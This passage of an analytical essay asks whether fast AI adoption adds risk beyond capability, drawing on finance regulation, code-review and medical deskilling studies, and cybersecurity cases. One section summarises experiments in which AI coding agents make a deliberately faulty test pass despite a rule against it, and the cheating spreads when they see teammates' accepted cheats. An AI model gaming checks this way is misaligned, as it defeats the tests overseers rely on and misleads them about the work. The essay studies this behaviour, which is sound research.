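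The regime was slow to start. Its rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the Treasury had not designated any companies when Breeden replied to the Treasury Committee on 1 April 2026. The committee had asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The FCA lists the first four designations, which came into force on 13 July, as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. The European Union has a similar regime and has designated 19 technology companies, according to iTnews' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry*.

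None of the nine British designations covers a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also sell AI models, but oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic. The Treasury has so far done what the committee asked with the largest cloud companies but not with the AI developers. This may be reasonable, since the Treasury can designate a supplier only if its failure would threaten the financial system, and in April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee saw no systemic risk from advanced AI.

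Waiting for that point is risky if adoption is fast, because designation takes time. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* puts the whole process at around six months. Suppose the 60 banks in the example all choose the same AI developer, and regulators recommend designation once 15 of them depend on it. If the banks adopt evenly over four years, about 22 will depend on the developer when oversight begins, compared with 45 if they adopt evenly over one year.

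Here the pace of adoption matters even if capability stays the same, because the delay is fixed and faster adoption lets more dependence build up during it. The government could reduce this effect by starting the process earlier, based on firms' plans instead of their existing dependence. It already has a good idea of those plans, since it is encouraging them. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), which came out the day after oversight of the first four suppliers began, calls for moving from pilots to "rapidly scaled AI across the entire sector".

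### What speed adds to dependence

Even if a sector took twenty years to fully adopt AI, it would still depend on the few companies that make the chips and run the cloud services, and its firms would still have moved staff to other work and connected one process to another. Faster adoption can add to these problems in two ways, but firms can remedy each without slowing down.

The first is that a firm in a hurry may drop its old process before the new one has been tested under stress. If a supplier has a serious outage once every two years on average, a bank that runs both processes side by side for three months has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one, compared with about 63 per cent if it runs both for two years. However, an outage is much easier to stage than a recession, because the bank can switch the AI service off one Saturday and find out whether its staff can cope. Silent degradation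 is harder to rehearse, but a bank can still check a sample of the AI's decisions by hand every week.

Speed can also lead firms to sign contracts before there are good alternatives. A bank that signs a five-year contract in the first year of a market will still be paying its original supplier in year five, even if better ones have appeared. If all 60 banks have done so, new suppliers will also struggle to find customers, and some may give up. Shorter contracts would avoid most of this, but they would probably cost more, and they wouldn't help a bank that had built so much around one supplier's product that leaving was impractical.

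Fast adopters might cope better with an outage, at least at first. A bank that switched to AI six months ago probably still employs people who used to do the work by hand, and it may still have the old software. When the last of the 60 banks adopts AI, the average bank will have been using it for six months if the rollout took one year, and for two years if it took four. So at the same level of adoption, the slower sector has had longer to lose its old fallbacks. It has also had longer to build new ones, such as a second supplier or a locally stored model, but only some banks will have done so.

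## How rapid adoption outruns human oversight

The people who could take over from a failed AI system are often best placed to notice that it has gone wrong. An organisation can keep all of them and still lose their oversight if they have more AI output than they can read, or if they stop questioning it because it is usually right. In some firms, nobody ever understood the system well enough to check it.

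### More output than reviewers can read

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where a committee of researchers selects the best new papers. It received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's organisers wrote that AI tools had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, or more if they did nothing to curb the growth. STOC's public list for 2027 shows 1,665 submissions, despite a new limit of five per author.

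The 2027 committee has 99 members. If three members assessed each paper, each member would have about 50 to assess, compared with 24 if there were 800 papers. The organisers fear that a flood of submissions would make meaningful discussion impossible. The problem is worse at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

The pace of growth plausibly matters here, because if submissions to STOC had grown by 20 per cent a year, they would have taken about four years to double, and the organisers could have enlarged the committee each year. But the figures show only that the workload has grown. It is not yet known whether papers get less attention, since STOC won't tell authors its decisions until February 2027.

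Before a software company adds a change to its program, another developer usually reads the change and either comments on it or approves it without comment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the attention given to this review, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed per month. The company reached that goal in ten months, by which time it was labelling about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written.

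By then it was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The table starts from 100 changes and applies He and colleagues' reported shares to these volumes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewer commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |

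The reviewers together commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, slightly more per reviewer, but the number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median length of a change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

So far, there is little sign of harm. The share of changes that only undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse. For example, the measures would miss a security hole nobody has found yet.

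This case is mainly evidence about the level of AI use, and the pace of adoption explains less of the strain on oversight than it appears to. Output per developer roughly doubled while total output tripled, which implies that the number of developers grew by about half, as did the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had twice as much to check because each developer was producing twice as much. That would also have happened if the doubling had taken four years. The extra time would have helped only if the company had used it to set aside more hours for review or to find a better way of doing it.

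A larger data set also suggests that people are reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent, while human comments per thousand lines fell by about half. However, the researchers could trace AI use in only 17 per cent of changes by the end of that period. Some AI use leaves no trace, but the decline in comments may also have other causes.

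Other studies seem to show the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of the five AI agents it covers drew more comments, on average, than changes from people. But this compares AI's work with people's, and an overloaded reviewer may give both less attention. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became rarer overall, but AI-written changes were still about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month.

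One result in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) suggests that oversight can catch up with adoption. In public software projects, the share of agent-written changes that nobody reviewed fell from over 50 per cent to about 12 per cent by February 2026, compared with about 14 per cent for human-written changes. The projects may have needed time to work out how to handle agents, in which case the early gap was partly due to the speed of adoption.

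### AI as a reviewer

One remedy is to let AI do some of the reviewing. The company in the study did this, and the share of changes that got an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. So at least 84 per cent of changes still had some kind of review in April 2026, compared with at least 89 per cent before. If AI reviewers can handle any increase in volume, pace matters much less than it does when review capacity is fixed.

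In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, the computer scientist Uriel Feige (2026) writes that AI tools can improve the speed and quality of research paper reviews. STOC now lets its reviewers use language models to check correctness and earlier work, but expects them to reach their own judgements.

AI review can also create work. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 project maintainers who adopted it with 1,902 who did not. When the AI had reviewed a human contributor's change, maintainers accepted it slightly faster. But they had about 10 per cent more changes to review, with 14 per cent more comments on each. The prospect of quick feedback apparently attracted more submissions.

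The increase in human submissions soon ended, and their number eventually fell below that of the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts, most of which follow fixed rules and don't use AI, kept rising and took longer to review. Maintainers weren't assigned the tool at random, so the ones who expected more work may have been more likely to use it. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) finds no correlation between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up, which also gives little support to the idea that AI review solves the problem.

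An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, since Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A person then has to decide how far to trust the reviewer, and people do not always judge this well.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose a loan officer checks 50 AI decisions a day. If the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the officer goes from seeing about one mistake a day to about one every four weeks, and careful checking starts to feel like a waste of time. After years of agreeing with the AI, the officer may also lose the ability to assess a loan without it.

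The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared those with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

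Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

However, the centres also became busier at the same time, because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier, which would make this another case of too much volume. That explanation fits the detection rate with AI, which was 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had managed before they had AI.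 Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the AI made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost. They also acknowledge that the biggest falls came at the two centres with the highest starting rates, which could be partly chance.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

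| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group did about as well in the last phase as in the first, though a modest loss remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a final rate of about 23 to 31 per cent.

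The two studies may both be right, because they tested different situations. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Doctors who are used to having AI may pay less attention without it, then recover once it is permanently removed. That would be reassuring about long-term skill but less so about sudden failures, because doctors whose AI suddenly broke down would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

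Most of the other evidence is reassuring. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found that their detection without it did not decline. An editorial on their study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal, although doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

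None of these studies varied how quickly hospitals adopted AI. Their evidence is about how much doctors come to rely on it. If AI caused the Polish result, it did so within about three months, so spreading a national rollout over four years wouldn't protect the doctors at any particular hospital.

A slow rollout could still let later hospitals learn from earlier ones, but only if the research is published in time. The Polish results came out in August 2025, more than three and a half years after the centres installed the AI, and the Norwegian results followed ten months later. If a country had started when the Polish centres did and taken four years, its rollout would have been nearly complete when the Polish results gave the first warning, and over by the time the Norwegian results provided evidence against that warning.

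### Systems that their users don't understand

Checking an AI system also requires somebody who knows how it can fail. STOC's organisers have a similar worry about authors who submit AI-generated papers they can't explain, so the conference now requires a video in which an author presents the work. A bank that buys an AI system usually doesn't have to show that anyone on its staff can explain it.

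*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation assumes firms understand and control the tools they use, and that this is often untrue of AI. For example, one company trains a model, and others may adapt it before a bank uses it. The bank may never hear about a weakness because a supplier keeps it confidential or hasn't noticed it. Other weaknesses appear only when several companies' technologies interact, so no single supplier could have warned the bank.

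Firms report gaps in their understanding and governance of AI. In a 2024 survey of nearly 120 financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in companies, and only one in five said their company had a mature model for governing AI agents. Both surveys rely on self-assessment. Some of the one in five may be overconfident, and some of the other companies may have hardly any agents to govern.

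These figures are from a single date, so they can't show whether understanding is falling as adoption rises. The 2026 British survey doesn't settle this either, because its published figures cover deep knowledge, not partial understanding.

As firms buy more of their important systems from outside suppliers, they could understand a smaller share of them even if their staff forget nothing. Suppose firms deeply understand 77 per cent of the important systems they build and 24 per cent of those they buy, matching the shares of respondents who reported deep knowledge of each in 2026. Outside suppliers' share of important systems rose from 35 to 53 per cent in two years, which would have cut the share that firms deeply understood from about 58 to 49 per cent.

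Whether slower adoption would help depends on why firms don't understand the AI systems they buy. If staff learn about a system by working with it, a firm that buys one system a year will understand more of what it uses than a firm that buys five at once. But if the supplier withholds the information, a firm could wait ten years and still not understand the system. A regulator could address that by requiring suppliers to disclose more, without slowing adoption.

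### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Even a firm that understood each of its AI agents might not know how they would behave together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but each problem had one test with a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited bypassing the tests or writing code to suit particular ones. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or they could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

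Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In other experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the file contained only honest work. All these agents ran on the same model under the same rule against cheating, so the risk depended on what they could see of one another's work.

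Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, this time without a label showing whether the check had accepted it. Vaid planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

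Copying may not explain all of this. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although there was no cheat to copy. The cheating also didn't last in the networks, where all the agents followed the rule on a second problem.

The connections between agents could also carry warnings. When honest agents told others that the test was faulty, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, instead of 30 per cent. But warnings worked much less well when a cheat was officially labelled "accepted". After seeing the same warning, 82 per cent of agents used a cheat with that label, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

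An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file, 34 per cent cheated anyway. The reviewer would probably have caught most of those too, so the bad code might never have reached a customer, but the firm would still have paid for a lot of useless work.

The choice of model mattered too. The 94 and 44 per cent figures come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But agents also started cheating without one. In one experiment, after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work.

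These results concern depth of integration, which increases when a firm lets its agents build on one another's work. Vaid didn't vary how quickly the agents became connected. A firm in a hurry might link hundreds of agents after testing each one alone, and with the OpenAI model those tests would have shown cheating in only 7 per cent of cases. But the firm could find the problem without a slow rollout by first testing a team of four agents, the size of Vaid's smallest teams.

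## Whether capability already explains the risk

Most of the evidence on herding, brittleness and lost oversight concerns how widely institutions use AI and how much authority they give it, so a sceptic could accept all of it and still doubt that pace matters. Perhaps better models spread faster, so that capability explains both the pace and the harm. Perhaps AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, or the harm comes from how much authority people give AI, regardless of how quickly they give it. Slow adoption could also be worse than fast adoption, even if fast adoption is risky.

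### Capability drives adoption

Firms have more reason to adopt AI as it becomes more capable. Goemans and colleagues expect more capable systems to spread more widely, which would make monoculture and cascading failures more serious. If capability completely determined how fast AI spread, pace would seem redundant as a separate risk variable.

The toy equation, R = aC(1 + mP) + sP, shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose pace (P) is always k times capability (C). Substituting kC for P gives the risk as:

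R = (a + sk)C + amkC²

Pace has dropped out of the equation, so anyone who knew C could predict the risk exactly. But pace could still be causing some of that risk. If a, s and k are all 1 and m is 0, the risk is 2C, and slowing adoption enough to halve k would reduce it to 1.5C with the same models. From such data, researchers could estimate only the sum a + sk, not s by itself, so to measure the effect of pace they need cases where pace and capability don't move together.

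In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe cases in which AI's adoption did not track its capability. ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in late 2022, with a model far weaker than today's. Stronger models then spread slowly through the same product. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Their use rose sharply when GPT-5 started choosing automatically between quick and slow answers. The automatic choice seems a more likely cause than the new model itself, because users no longer had to find the thinking option.

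Institutions also buy weak systems. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The case shows that adoption can get ahead of capability, but the essay doesn't report how quickly hospitals installed the tool, so we can't tell from it whether adoption was fast.

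The recent rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks is harder to interpret, because uptake and capability have probably both contributed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September 2026. The attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their AI agents use hacking tools that give a typical attacker no new capability, which suggests faster uptake of existing abilities. But an agent's skill in using those tools is itself a capability, and the NCSC says that cheap, capable open models have helped to lower attackers' costs. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that progress in frontier models was changing the risks for every organisation.

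The ChatGPT cases are therefore better evidence against this objection. They show that the pace of integration can change a lot with little change in capability, but they don't show that the faster uptake caused any additional harm.

### Whether diffusion limits its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from its effects more than most, saying that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from deploying it, not from developing it. But they expect AI to spread slowly, with its largest effects taking decades. If they are right, the pace of integration is self-limiting and there is little need to worry about it.

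They divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide to use the products, and finally organisations and legal systems adjust to them. They argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can go, so faster invention does little to speed up the later stages.

The harm that mistakes could cause limits how quickly companies can develop products. AlphaZero learned to play chess in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a simulated game hurts nobody. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars gathered more data, which improved the cars further. This took more than two decades because developers had to keep each expansion small enough to be safe. Developers may also have to repeat the process in each industry, or even in each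 firm, because much of what organisations know is unwritten.

Users then need time to reorganise their work. The productivity benefits of electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion is slowest where the stakes are highest. Many tools that predict people's behaviour for important decisions, such as those in criminal justice, still rely on regression, a decades-old statistical technique. More complex models are harder to test for every situation that might arise, as the sepsis tool showed.

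They also think popular statistics exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI within two years, but by the estimates they cite, its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. ChatGPT's early growth also slowed sharply. A year after reaching 100 million users, it apparently had only about 200 million. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

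Brookings, an American think tank, also expects adoption to be costly and uneven in the medium term, partly because firms will have to do new work to catch errors and oversee the AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor updated their position in November 2026. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and placed its outlook on a chart with two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, expecting superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing improvements in capability. Others take only the obstacles seriously, and often work to limit adoption and protect existing professions.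 Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and think too few other people do.

They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace more than capability does. But they also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they list the pace of diffusion among the topics that need better evidence. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", provided that preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself. This is close to accepting the policy claim that pace should be measured and managed separately.

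Figures from 2026 partly support them. Generative AI's share of American working hours is still below 10 per cent. But a national average can hide rapid change in particular companies and industries. The software company that He and colleagues studied was labelling about 90 per cent of its code changes as AI-written within ten months of setting its target. In British finance, a heavily regulated industry, the number of important AI systems from outside suppliers grew by more than half in two years.

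Narayanan and Kapoor also write that users need time to benefit from a new product and to learn to avoid its risks. But firms can start using AI before they have learned to use it well. A bank could install a lending model in a month and spend four years discovering its faults. If learning is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it could widen the control gap (AI use without testing, supervision and fallbacks). Their example of electricity fits this reading, since factories had electric power long before they knew how to use it well.

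The speed limits also come partly from institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from using AI irresponsibly. These restraints don't stop criminals, and governments can weaken them. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions that hold back AI's benefits, for example by asking whether drug testing could be faster. Some of those reforms could remove the limits that made rapid diffusion seem unlikely in 2025, unless the new institutions protect people equally well.

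Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself. For now, they make a good case against expecting AI to transform every industry at once, but they don't rule out dangerously fast adoption in a few industries that everyone else depends on.

### Whether authority is what matters

Another objection is that pace is only a proxy for the level or depth of integration. A bank that lets AI approve loans without review takes a larger risk than one that uses it to draft notes, whether adoption took six months or ten years. Firms that adopt AI quickly may also use it more widely and give it more authority, which would make pace look dangerous even if it had no effect of its own.

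Much of the evidence fits this view. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model of bank runs, the danger depends on the share of traders that are AI, and in Vaid's experiments it depends on what agents can see of one another's work. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that diffusion depends on learning, though people often mistake it for a question of speed. It describes organisations that add AI to existing work without making clear who is accountable, which leaves users to judge the outputs and deal with the errors. An organisation could make that mistake whether it adopted AI quickly or slowly.

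The best reply is that knowing the level and depth of integration isn't enough to tell whether controls have kept up. Two hospitals can give the same AI system the same authority over the same share of patients, but only one may have learned when to overrule it. If the other adopted the system in a hurry, pace could explain the difference.

Measuring the control gap is largely enough to judge the harm at any given moment, so a sceptic could argue that the gap is the real variable and that anyone who can measure it does not need to know how quickly it built up. But pace also helps to predict the gap. Suppose two sectors each use AI in 30 per cent of their institutions, with the same authority and no control gap. A supervisor who measured only the level, depth and gap would see no difference between them. Each sector can add controls at 1.5 percentage points a month, but adoption grows by 5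 points a month in one and by 1 point in the other. After six months, the first has a gap of 21 points and the second has none.

Pace therefore probably does most of its harm through the control gap, so it is an indirect cause of risk. The objection is more persuasive about remedies, because if unsupervised authority causes most of the damage, requiring a person to approve important decisions may help more than rolling out the same unsupervised system over four years.

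### The dangers of going slowly

Delay does harm when AI works better than what it replaces. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and self-driving cars would halve that number. If the country replaced its cars evenly over four years instead of one, the average car would switch 18 months later, and about 750 more people would die. The slower rollout would be safer only if it prevented more than 750 deaths in other ways, such as by revealing a serious software fault before every car had it.

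Unused capability might also build up and then come into use all at once. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. An industry that delayed adoption for a year and then gave in to competition would adopt much more powerful systems with no experience of the weaker ones. The sudden rise in the use of ChatGPT's thinking models was a small and apparently harmless example of people quickly taking up an unused capability.

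This argument assumes that sudden uptake is dangerous, so it supports the claim that pace matters. It counts against a long delay followed by a rush. Institutions that adopted AI steadily could gain experience while models improved, and might also avoid the faults of early versions.

Early use also reveals problems that private tests miss. OpenAI and some other developers have long defended releasing successive models to the public partly on these grounds. They say that society can then adapt in steps and developers can fix what goes wrong. Goemans and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, agree that developers can't foresee every use of their models. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations soon after its release in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers hadn't expected people to talk to it for so long.

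But a developer can improve its models gradually and still release each one to hundreds of millions of people on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that new internet users in the 1990s had some protection because computers became cheaper and connections faster only gradually, and that AI users no longer have this protection. Developers learn best from releasing a model when the first failures are visible and easy to reverse, as Sydney's were. If a lending model has a fault that appears only in a recession, a developer that released it early to every bank would discover the fault too late.

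The most urgent case for speed comes from cybersecurity, because attackers won't wait for defenders. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. The security firm Calif then used AI to help develop working attacks.

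*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif found the first flaw in August with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A Google team found the flaws independently some weeks later. Calif used no special tools and only generally available models, which attackers could also have used, although it thought that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone was already trying to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out. If defenders had waited another year to search old software with AI, attackers would have had much longer to exploit what they found.

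OpenAI calls the case evidence of a "Defender's Window", a period in which defenders can find serious flaws before criminals do. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme for defenders with few resources. Whittaker reports that the expected wave of mass break-ins didn't follow the release of the fixes. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

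The PHP case is evidence that AI speeds up the search for flaws, but the later steps didn't speed up to match. The PHP Foundation receives more bug reports than before with about the same number of contributors, and millions of websites and servers still lacked the fixes at the end of October. If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the backlog grows, just as it does when banks adopt lending models faster than supervisors can check them. The researchers also delayed releasing the details for months while the largest web hosts prepared, and Whittaker thinks this probably prevented many break-ins.

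British officials think attackers have an advantage. In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon warned that defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes someone else's server, whereas a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent shuts down the wrong machine. At that time officials had seen record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks, though the agency reported a marked rise two months later.

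The NCSC says that attackers' use of AI leaves less room for error at organisations that neglect basic security, but it doesn't conclude that established practices are obsolete. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes a speech in which the agency's head, Richard Horne, blames weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long. Horne also says that AI is helping companies find and fix flaws faster than ever. An organisation can install those fixes promptly without using AI itself, so the agency's warnings support faster repairs more directly than faster adoption of AI in general.

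A country can also adopt AI at different paces for different uses. A hospital could start using AI this month to look for weaknesses in its software, but take several years to let AI recommend treatments. The case for adopting AI quickly in cyber defence is strong, but it has little bearing on how fast banks should automate lending.

### Four combinations of capability and pace

If capability completely determined pace, weak systems would always spread slowly and strong ones quickly. In practice, both weak and strong systems have spread slowly in some cases and quickly in others. "Weak" and "strong" are rough labels here, since no single test covers chatbots, cars and programming.

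| | Slow uptake | Fast uptake |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower capability** | Doctors asking chatbots for a second opinion: 11 per cent in 2023, 12 per cent in 2024 | ChatGPT at launch: about 100 million users in two months |
| **Higher capability** | Self-driving cars: more than two decades of development, then resistance despite their safety | AI-written code at one software company: about 90 per cent of changes after a ten-month push |

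The top row is the most informative because it compares uses of the same kind of technology at about the same time. Curious people tried chatbots at once, while few doctors started using them to check diagnoses. The stakes, habits and rules were different, so capability alone can't explain the difference in pace.

The bottom row is less clear because self-driving cars weren't good enough for most of those two decades, so weak capability explains some of their slow uptake. Only the resistance to cars that are already safer than human drivers clearly counts as slow uptake of a strong system.

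The table can't show whether fast uptake did more harm, because the four cases differ in too many other ways. He and colleagues found little sign of harm at the software company, while the slow uptake of self-driving cars has presumably cost lives. ChatGPT's spread had effects that surprised most observers, including what Narayanan and Kapoor call "AI psychosis", but feared harms such as AI manipulation of elections had not materialised by September 2025.

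### A study that could separate them

A better test would fix the model, the final level of use and the AI's authority, and change only the pace. Suppose an insurer has 80 offices that assess claims. It picks two AI models, one clearly more capable than the other, and doesn't update either during the study. Each model goes to 40 offices. In each group, 20 offices chosen at random raise the AI's share of decisions from zero to 60 per cent over three months, and the other 20 take 18 months. The AI has the same authority in every office.

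The offices would start on dates spread over a year. If they all started together, a stormy winter with unusual claims would hit all the fast offices at one stage of adoption and all the slow ones at another. Staggered dates alone would show only the effect of adopting AI, so the study would also need the two speeds to show the effect of adopting it quickly.

The insurer would record the model version, every AI decision and every time a person overruled one. Auditors who didn't know which office a claim came from would recheck a random sample. Researchers would then compare serious errors per AI decision, beginning when each office reached 60 per cent. From the toy equation, the difference between fast and slow offices should be:

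Extra risk from fast adoption = (amC + s) × difference in pace

Suppose fast adoption adds 4 serious errors per 10,000 decisions with the weaker model, which has a capability score of 1, and 6 with the stronger model, which has a score of 2. Each point of capability then adds 2 errors to the effect of pace, which supports the multiplier claim. The other 2 errors would remain at a capability of zero, which supports the claim that pace is a separate cause. This split requires a capability scale on which 2 means twice as much as 1, and no existing test guarantees that. It would be safer to ask only whether fast adoption did extra harm with the weaker model and whether it did more with the stronger one.

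Human override records would help explain any difference. If overrides fell, staff might have learned which decisions need attention, or they might have stopped checking. The model doesn't change, so the fall couldn't be due to improvements in it. The insurer could find out which explanation is right by adding a few known errors to the queue and correcting them before any customer was affected.

Outsiders can't run this test with public data, because the filings that Meng and Chen used don't show when an adviser adopted AI or reliably identify the model version. Meng and Chen describe a study by Sheng and colleagues that infers a fund's reliance on generative AI from how well AI-generated signals explain changes in its holdings. That might help outsiders date adoption, but it wouldn't show who overruled the model.

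A cheaper study could use a supplier's waiting list. If customers who applied in the same week got the same model months apart, only because the supplier was short of staff, their start dates would be nearly random. But they would still choose how fast to integrate the model after that, and a careless firm might both hurry and make more mistakes.

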